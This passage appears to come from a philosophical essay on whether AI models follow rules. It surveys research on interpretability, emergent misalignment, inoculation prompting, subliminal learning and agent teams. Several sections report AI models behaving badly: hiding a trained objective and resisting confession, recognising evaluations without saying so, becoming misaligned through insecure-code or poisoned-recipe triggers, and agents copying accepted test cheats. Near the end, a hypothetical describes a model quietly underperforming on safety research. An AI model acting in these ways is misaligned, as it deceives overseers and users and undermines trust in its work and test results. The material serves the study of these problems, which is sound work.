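In the test of recursion, the prompt gave a rule for adding two numbers column by column, and the model had to write down every intermediate step. The larger Qwen3 model gave the correct sum for 90 out of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, and for 39 out of 100 pairs of 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the procedure it was given. The model may still have followed some rule in the other 66 cases, since it could have found the sum in another way and then recorded the steps incorrectly.

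Barman and colleagues also trained models on sums up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. One model, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 per cent of sums right within that range, 13.6 per cent with numbers of 31 or 32 digits, and 2.3 per cent with numbers of 33 or 34. They take such a sudden drop as a sign that a model hasn't learned the rule, because a model that had learned it would fail gradually as it ran short of memory or precision.

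That inference seems too quick. An eight-digit calculator also fails abruptly at nine digits, but this doesn't show that it wasn't adding shorter numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure. One of their experiments suggests that representation matters a good deal. When they gave a small model extra information about which digits line up, but none about carrying, its score on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training rose from zero to 34.2 per cent.

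The ten models in the main experiments were much weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Kripke's argument doesn't depend on those scores. It applies equally to the proposed tests, which are also finite, so they can provide better evidence that a model has a general procedure but can't prove it.

### What a perfect score is worth

People routinely rely on finite tests. The essay *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that schools examine children in addition and manufacturers test their chips without first refuting Kripke's sceptic. A nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly would pass her exam, and no teacher would ask her to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. OpenAI's o1-mini model could also do the four-digit problems but scored 69.2 per cent on the six-by-eight-digit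 ones, and it's not obvious that the child would do better.

Besides counting correct answers, teachers ask a child to show her working, and they may forgive a slip if she uses the right method. The essay expresses doubt that this carries over to language models, because a model's written steps are more output and may not show how it reached the answer. The 66 correct sums with faulty records give that doubt some support.

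A test can still establish a good deal about reliability. If a model correctly answers all 3,000 randomly chosen sums in a test, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, because a model with that error rate would pass only about one time in twenty (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to sums drawn in the same way, and it doesn't establish that the model gets any particular untested sum right. For the network that adds modulo 113 but gives 5 for 68 + 57, a test of 3,000 different pairs, chosen at random from the 12,769, would miss that pair about three times in four.

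Running all the pairs would reveal the 5, but it wouldn't show how the network gets its answers.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and his colleagues worked out step by step how a small *transformer* added modulo 113. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and this one had learned from examples alone.

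The network treats each number as a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. To add 68 and 57, it turns the hand through 68/113 of a circle and then through another 57/113. The hand goes once round and stops at 12/113. The network does this with sines and cosines. If w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, then:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network uses this and the matching formula for sines to give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 when c is the correct answer and lower otherwise. With k = 1, the wrong answer 13 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 12. With k = 35, it scores about −0.37. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of k. Nanda and his colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the waves they had identified, but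 kept working when they removed the others.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn the same task by another method. They called the first method the clock and the second the pizza. A network using the pizza method finds the point midway between the two positions on the circle and computes the answer from it. When the two positions are almost opposite, the midpoint lies near the centre and gives very little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on circles with other values of k.

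A clock network and a pizza network could give the same answers to all 12,769 sums, so even a complete test wouldn't show which method a network used. The snapshot does contain this difference, and researchers have learned to identify it by inspecting the weights. Whether it is a difference of rule depends on what we mean by the rule. The networks conform to different rules if the rule is the procedure itself. If it is addition modulo 113, they conform to the same rule by different methods, as two people might if one added in columns and the other used an abacus.

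Inspection can also provide evidence about untested cases. The clock method treats all pairs alike, so an inspector who understood it and had checked 4,000 pairs would have reason to expect correct answers to the rest. If the network gave 5 for 68 + 57, she could look for the cause and might find that the waves happened to score 5 slightly too high, or that a separate part of the network did nothing except change that one answer. The second finding would suggest that someone had included the 5 in the training. Real networks from the two laboratories would probably differ in this way.

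### A model that adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to reverse-engineer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that people can often label, such as "the first number ends in 6". They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, and tested the results by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

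When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One route approximates the total, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for totals near 92. The other deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The model had done more than memorise the sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of costs and astronomical measurements, and it helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998.

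Asked to explain briefly how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers found the same two routes in this longer exchange, and no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

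The model probably wasn't following the rule about carrying, although it can state that rule. It could still have been adding. A shopper who works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, and then tells her son that she carried the 1, has still added, even though she described her method wrongly.

A harder possibility is that the model follows the rule "make a rough estimate and give the nearest number with the right last digit". If it estimated 68 + 57 at about 118, it would answer 115, the nearest number ending in 5. An inspector could explain exactly how the model produced 115, but that answer would be a mistake if the model was trying to add and correct if it was following the rule about estimates. Kripke made the same point about machines in general.

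If the model then checks 115 by working through the columns and withdraws it, it is treating the sum as the standard and the estimate as a means of reaching it. The tracing of 36 + 59 does not test whether the model would do this. It shows that the model conformed to the rule for addition through a fairly general mechanism and described that mechanism incorrectly, but not whether addition was a standard for the model or only for the people reading its answer.

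The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The substitute only approximates the original model, and the method doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. According to Anthropic, tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A diagram without a carrying step is therefore good, but not conclusive, evidence that the model didn't use one.

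### Searching for a hidden objective

Inspection has also helped researchers study rules that a model has been trained to conceal. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a variant of Claude a hidden objective, and Lindsey and colleagues describe how it worked. The variant was trained on invented reports that *reward models*, the networks that score answers during training, had odd preferences, such as for chocolate in any recipe or for poems that end with a verse about the poem. Further training rewarded the variant for catering to some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to cater to other preferences from the reports that its training had never rewarded.

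Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these preferences. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one case when they gave the model the same sentences outside a conversation. When they suppressed this group of features at the end of a poem, the model's chance of beginning its extra verse fell from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent.

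When the model recommended chocolate for soup, by contrast, the general features played some part, but most of the effect came from features connected with recipes. Training had apparently produced both a general policy of pleasing the reward model and a separate habit of mentioning chocolate. The two could be distinguished inside the model, but not from any single recommendation of chocolate, because both produced the same answer.

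These researchers knew what they were looking for, which made their task easier. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set up a harder search. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained four models, two on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They also trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model without knowing its behaviour. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if one was right.

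An agent that could only converse with the model under investigation succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another AI model to write many different text openings and collected the investigated model's continuations, without inspecting that model's internals. Tools that examined internal activity helped a little with some of the models trained on documents, and hardly at all with those trained on demonstrations. With the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, tools that had helped with other models often made the results worse.

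Sometimes a tool brought up the right evidence and the agent still failed. It might use the tool too little, miss the evidence among irrelevant results, or not see what the evidence implied. So a fact can be in a snapshot, and even appear on an inspector's screen, without anyone recognizing it.

Training records can make such a search much easier, since an auditor who reads thousands of training documents about flattery will soon think to check for it. But they aren't always necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one network puts a model's internal activity into words and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The two networks are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model,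 agents with this tool could succeed without access to the model's training data.

The agents discovered how the model behaved. Their success doesn't show whether training also determines which of its acts are mistakes.

When Anthropic used the same tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it, and then even a large random sample of test answers would be a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests.

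### How much of a large model anyone can read

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes. Complete explanations have proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

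One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less about how they reached an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Researchers therefore have more need to examine what happens inside a model, even though a complete explanation of it has become less likely.

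Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from trying to reconstruct whole mechanisms to working on problems where it could measure its progress. The success with modular addition had not led to an equally complete account of a large language model.

Cammarata is less cautious in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that people can now understand most of the individual units in models with up to trillions of weights, and attributes the earlier difficulty of interpreting units to poor tools and ordinary design faults in early networks. Many researchers had instead believed that units were hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit to save space. In an improved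 version of one image network, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and someone could know what each unit responds to without knowing what the whole network does with it. In a small example, Barman and colleagues trained a model to represent numbers better. They could then read the last digit of a sum from its internal activity 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent without this training, but the model still failed on longer sums. If Cammarata is right, though, reading a snapshot is less difficult in practice than the two teams' changes of direction suggest.

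### What Rice's theorem implies

Some writers think mathematics sets a limit that better tools could not remove. They often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it gives the sum of any two whole numbers. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

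No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it adds two numbers. Suppose one could. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then adds the two numbers in its input. The new program adds exactly when P eventually stops, because otherwise it never reaches the addition. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

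*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI system is safe in an unlimited range of situations. It also notes the theorem's limits. The theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is built, so it doesn't prevent anyone from checking how many layers a network has. It also rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so a proof about a particular program is still possible. For example, a student can prove that a ten-line program for column addition is correct.

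The undecidability result doesn't apply directly to a finite network. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and if its inputs have a fixed size, there are finitely many of them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that with inputs of L binary digits, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. A computer could check all 12,769 sums modulo 113 in a moment. But a network that adds any two 30-digit numbers has about 10⁶⁰ possible input pairs. At a billion billion pairs a second, checking them would take about 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

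An inspector could try reasoning about the weights instead of running every input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that checking even simple properties of some common kinds of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst cases as networks grow. A particular network may still be easy to check, as the clock networks were once researchers understood them.

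Rice's theorem would become relevant again for a model with unlimited memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that transformers can carry out any computation if they can store numbers with unlimited precision, but real hardware rounds numbers. A model that can keep writing to an external file comes closer to having unlimited memory, though its disk space is still finite.

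Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't support the constitutive reading. The text of a program mathematically determines whether the program adds, even though no general procedure can work out the answer from the text. Kripke asks a separate question, which is whether a physical machine is running that program.

### Unread facts and absent facts

To tell whether a fact is missing from a snapshot or inspectors have failed to read it, we can ask whether two systems with identical snapshots could differ in that respect. They could not differ in how they would answer 68 + 57 given the same random draws, in whether they use the clock or the pizza method, or in whether a particular feature makes them mention chocolate. If nobody can discover these facts about a model, the tools or the time available are inadequate, and better tools might reveal them.

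Two systems with identical snapshots could differ in how they were trained. Proponents of the history view and the present-state view disagree about whether the systems could also differ in which of their answers are mistakes. Progress in interpretability won't settle this, because both sides can accept every discovery about the weights and still disagree about the standard for what counts as a mistake.

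Suppose an inspector could read the two identical networks perfectly, and found a part in each that did nothing except produce 5 for 68 + 57. She would have good reason to conclude that someone had trained each network on a table containing that entry, but she would be wrong about one of them.

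## Experiments that change a model's training or surroundings

Researchers would struggle to create the two identical networks on purpose, because different training nearly always leads to different weights. They can, however, train copies of a model in different ways and compare the results, or keep the weights fixed and change the model's surroundings. Both kinds of experiment have found large effects, some of which seem at first to directly support the history view or the practice view.

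### A hundred runs of the same training

In an early experiment, described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* (trained further) 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on the same set of examples. Each example paired two sentences, and the model had to classify the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small component that turned BERT's output into one of the three answers.

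On new examples of the same sort, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two runs agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs that expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies anything made up of its own words. This shortcut would lead from "The doctor visited the lawyer" to the conclusion that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, the runs scored from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

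The runs resemble people who agree on every small sum but give different answers to 68 + 57. Even the best runs did only modestly better than chance, so none had clearly mastered the grammar. The difference between the runs is in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the relatively successful runs and the ones that relied on the shortcut form two separate groups. Roughly, performance does not collapse along the way if one gradually changes the weights of one successful run into those of another, but it does if one changes them into those of a run that uses the shortcut.

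This is awkward for the view that the training examples settle which rule a model learns, since all 100 runs had the same examples. A defender of the history view can accept every score and reply that the runs shared one standard but differed in how well they met it. The people who labeled the examples understood English and would have said that the doctor's visit doesn't imply the lawyer's. A present-state theorist can also accept every score, but could say that a run that consistently applied the shortcut was following a different rule, and following it well.

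### Insecure code for a security course

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code. The user hadn't asked for security flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison in four families of models, all of which became less aligned after training on the insecure code.

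One control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for flawed code as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. Learning to write vulnerable programs therefore did not by itself make the models malicious. The habits they picked up depended on whether the training examples showed them sabotaging a customer's program or helping to teach a class with the same code.

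Wittgenstein's examples also put one activity in two settings, but the control does not prove that he was right about rules. The request was part of the text that the model processed during training, so it affected how training changed the weights. The two models ended up with different weights as well as different pasts.

Researchers have found some of what changed inside such models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters. One of them, a "toxic persona", had the most control over the bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a small group of patterns that existed in the model before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent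 to none. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Changing a model's present activity therefore made it behave much like one trained on insecure code, even though it had no such history.

The control models, trained on the security-course version, also sometimes gave misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that this happened a small fraction of the time when conversations began with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model did not give misaligned answers after the same opening. The trained models had learned something closer to behaving well except when a conversation resembled the security course.

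Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately created exceptions like this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 per cent were ordinary and 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned feeling bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, up to 90 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but those trained with 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time when they had to write the answer inside Python code.

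Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues trained some of their models on 10,000 such examples, but a cue from the original training could still bring back the misconduct. Both results can be right, because the harmless examples may repair a model's ordinary behaviour without removing its response to the cue. Training can therefore produce a rule with an unexpected exception, like the one Kripke invented, that an ordinary test can miss.

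### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

Two groups independently turned the idea behind the security-course control into a method called *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave it out when the model is in use. In the simplest case, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When they kept the answers the same but began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without them.

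The method also works when models are trained on insecure code. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each training example, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. An instruction saying that the model's code often had a subtle error also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instructions that work make the trained behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in every conversation.

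Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They trained a model on programs that passed the one test the user had shown but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more programs that worked, and with two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before this training. Instructions about something else, such as not using the language C#, worked much less well, so not just any change of prompt between training and use will do. The wording can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less inclined to agree with users' mistakes later, but much of the benefit vanished when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

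*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes the same split in models trained with rewards. Two models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt when the prompt included an inoculating sentence, but almost never without it.

The history view can explain these results well. A program that passes only the visible test is a cheat if the user wanted a general program, but not if she asked for one that passes only that test. On this view, feedback that favours such programs gives the model a different function in each case. But the instruction has its effect by changing the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) shows that later prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to the one the training instruction had produced. An investigator could measure that similarity in the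 finished model.

Tan and colleagues also found that the same training affected two models differently because of their earlier training. They first trained a model to answer in German when the instructions said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they said "You are Bob". They then trained it only on German answers as Alice, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Another copy that went through only the second stage answered in German as Bob too. The effect of the second stage therefore depended on the first, but only through the weights that the first stage had left. The second stage would have had the same effect if an engineer had saved those weights to a new file and forgotten where they came from.

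### Owls in a list of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from training data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. A teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes develops a preference for cats. Tan and colleagues reproduced this *subliminal learning* with owls and about 30,000 lists. When they asked for a favourite animal in 50 different ways, the original model said "owl" about 10 per cent of the time and the student 25 per cent.

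The teacher and student usually have to share an origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student named cats 2.0 per cent of the time before training on lists from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill can also pass between models in this way. A teacher that had learned to count letters improved a student built from the same base model, but a student built from a different one scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. Direct training raised that student's score to 80.9 per cent, which shows that it could learn the task.

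Transfer can also occur when teacher and student do not share an origin, though the effect is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and order of training text they could vary separately. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the text both differed, 19 per cent did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also dispute the claim that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They found transfer without LoRA, though only in a model with 160 million weights.

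The lists carried a trace of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with one drawn at random. The only information they kept was how often the teacher had used each number as the first in a list. The randomised lists still produced between 40 and 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another.

Someone who read all 30,000 lists the student was trained on would find nothing about owls. To predict the result, they would need to know which model wrote the lists and which weights the student started with. Explaining a model's behaviour can therefore require facts about its history that aren't in its training examples.

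This doesn't show that the student now has a rule about owls. Training favoured weights that predicted the numbers, and naming owls did nothing to improve those predictions. The preference changed because the same weights are involved in both. For Millikan, being visible to predators was an effect of the hoverfly's mechanism but not its function, and the preference for owls seems to be the same kind of side effect. So does the praise for Nazis from models trained on insecure code, because nobody rewarded them for it. In these cases training caused a habit without making it correct by any standard. The history view has to distinguish such side effects from selected functions, so its defenders can't count every effect of training as evidence for it.

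### Agents that see a cheat accepted

The remaining experiments do not change the model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer.

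When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, where a program had marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid then varied the record to find out why, showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that agents took acceptance as permission. But permission can't be the only reason. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. The record also showed them code that passed, which no honest solution could do.

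Cheating could spread far from a single source. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No submission carried a label. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because most of the cheating neighbours began cheating during the experiment, and anything else that encouraged cheating on a particular problem would widen the gap. Cheating clearly depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem cheated. It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

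Theories that base rules on communal correction may not fit these agents as well as they seem to. Vaid describes the acceptance label as supplying a group norm, and the agents did follow it, but their instructions still forbade the cheat, which is why Vaid counted it as a violation. Like the country where every school teaches that 68 + 57 is 135, a team in which everybody cheats can be wrong by a standard it already has. The label was also a poor example of correction, because it came from a program that couldn't distinguish a cheat from a solution. Warnings from honest teammates were closer to real correction. They worked fairly well when the cheat had no label, with 20 per cent of agents cheating, but 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning once the record marked the cheat as accepted.

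### One agent or a team of nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

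A single agent usually protected the patients better than a team did. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager who divided the work into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The size of the gap also depended on the task. When the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

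Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave helping to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the patients it would miss or try to fix the problem. After statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, a single agent's advantage across all the models fell from 24 points to 4. This is a correlation, and it was weaker in the recommender task. Attempts to repair the teams give more direct evidence. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The sepsis teams improved most when one programmer was in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements.

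A programmer agent that finishes its own part and ignores the missed patients has followed its instructions. The same weights produce an agent that checks the whole program when that is its job. Any question about which rule the model follows on patients' safety should therefore specify the role it has been given.

It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a refusal. Suppose a model completed fewer coding tasks when its developers called them safety research than when they called the same tasks research on making models more capable, and it didn't say that it was doing worse work. The scores alone wouldn't show whether the model was holding back because it objected to the research or the description had merely disrupted its work. The poor results would be failures by the developers' standard in both cases, but by the model's own standard they would be successes if it was holding back and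 failures if its work was disrupted.

### Causing a rule and being part of it

The training experiments leave little doubt that a model's past affects how it handles new cases. The constitutive claim is a different one, that the past is part of what makes it true that a system follows one rule and not another. The difference is like that between a scar and a war wound. Shrapnel can cause a scar, but a car crash could have caused the same scar. It is a war wound only if someone got it in a war. The experiments can show what training does to a model, but not whether following a rule is more like having a scar or having a war wound.

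The differently trained models in these comparisons had different weights as well as different pasts, so the results can't show that the past matters apart from its effect on the weights. Separating the two would require models with the same weights and different pasts. We already know that such models would give the same answers, because the past affects present behaviour only through the traces it has left. Defenders of the history view expect this too. They disagree with their opponents about which of those answers would be mistakes, and counting the answers provides no evidence about that.

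The experiments help with the practical question of finding out what a model will do. Someone who knew about the poisoned fish recipes would know to ask about fishing trips. Auditors of models with hidden behaviours could likewise use training records to work out what to check. But a person who understood the weights completely could find the same exception without the records.

The experiments on surroundings show that weights alone don't determine what a system does. A present-state theorist can easily accept this, because a disposition is a tendency to do something in given circumstances. A model that cheats 7 per cent of the time when alone and 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat has both tendencies all along. The agents also had different snapshots when they wrote their code, since one had read a record containing a cheat and another had not. Vaid's follow-up experiments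 suggest that most of the influence came from the text of the conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

The present-state theorist has more trouble saying which of these tendencies reveals the rule. gpt-5.6-luna may follow the rule against cheating but be easily led astray, or it may follow the rule "don't cheat unless the team's cheats are accepted" rather well. On Warren's theory, the answer depends on whether an accepted cheat interferes with the agent's thinking, as drink interferes with a person's. Reading a teammate's code is a normal part of programming, so it is hard to count it as interference of that kind. We could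 count it because developers and users don't want agents to be swayed by what they read, but that reason depends on people outside the snapshot.

It would help to know whether an agent treats its own cheating as a lapse. Vaid came close to testing this by showing agents a cheat, presented as their own earlier attempt and marked as accepted, and then giving them the same problem again. Their instructions still banned the cheat, but 72 of the 84 agents cheated. They evidently didn't see the earlier attempt as something to correct, although the "accepted" mark may have persuaded them that nobody was enforcing the ban.

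## What the distinction changes in judging AI systems

A company deciding whether to use such an agent may not care whether the agent treats its own cheating as a lapse. The company wants to know how often the agent will cheat, on which tasks, and what would stop it. On a *deflationary* view, nobody concerned with safety needs to know more than this, because what matters is what a system would do in use, not whether it follows its rules or merely conforms to them. For example, whether a machine's customers lose money depends on whether it overcharges them, not on whether it accepts the rule for addition.

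The view concerns what a system *would* do, including in situations no test has covered. Someone who holds it can therefore agree that test scores mislead, and can study weights and training records as much as anyone else. They claim only that once we know how the system would behave, nothing else matters in practice.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law should require developers to design AI agents that refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for tell them to. They think this matters most in government, where an agent might read tax records or start legal proceedings. They don't want programmers to translate statutes into code, because current models can already read laws and reason about them. They give priority to the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law rather than insisting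 on obedience to every law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk.

The proposal assumes that an AI agent can have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues call something a *legal actor* if the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. A legal actor needs no rights. Young children have rights but few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to an entity having duties but no rights. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for this is slavery, and reject it as a model. An AI agent qualifies as a legal actor because it can work out whether an action would be illegal and change what it does. If a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so, even though we don't blame ordinary knives for stabbings.

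Most crimes also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents may have such states, in the sense of plans and dispositions, but they suggest that whether agents have them may be the wrong question. They would ask which way of attributing mental states best protects people, which applies the deflationary view to law. A court might presume that an agent knew whatever its prompt contained, or treat its written reasoning as evidence of what it intended. If no such method worked, legislators could write separate offences for AI agents that require no state of mind. An agent that obtained someone's property by a false statement would then commit the offence whatever it believed.

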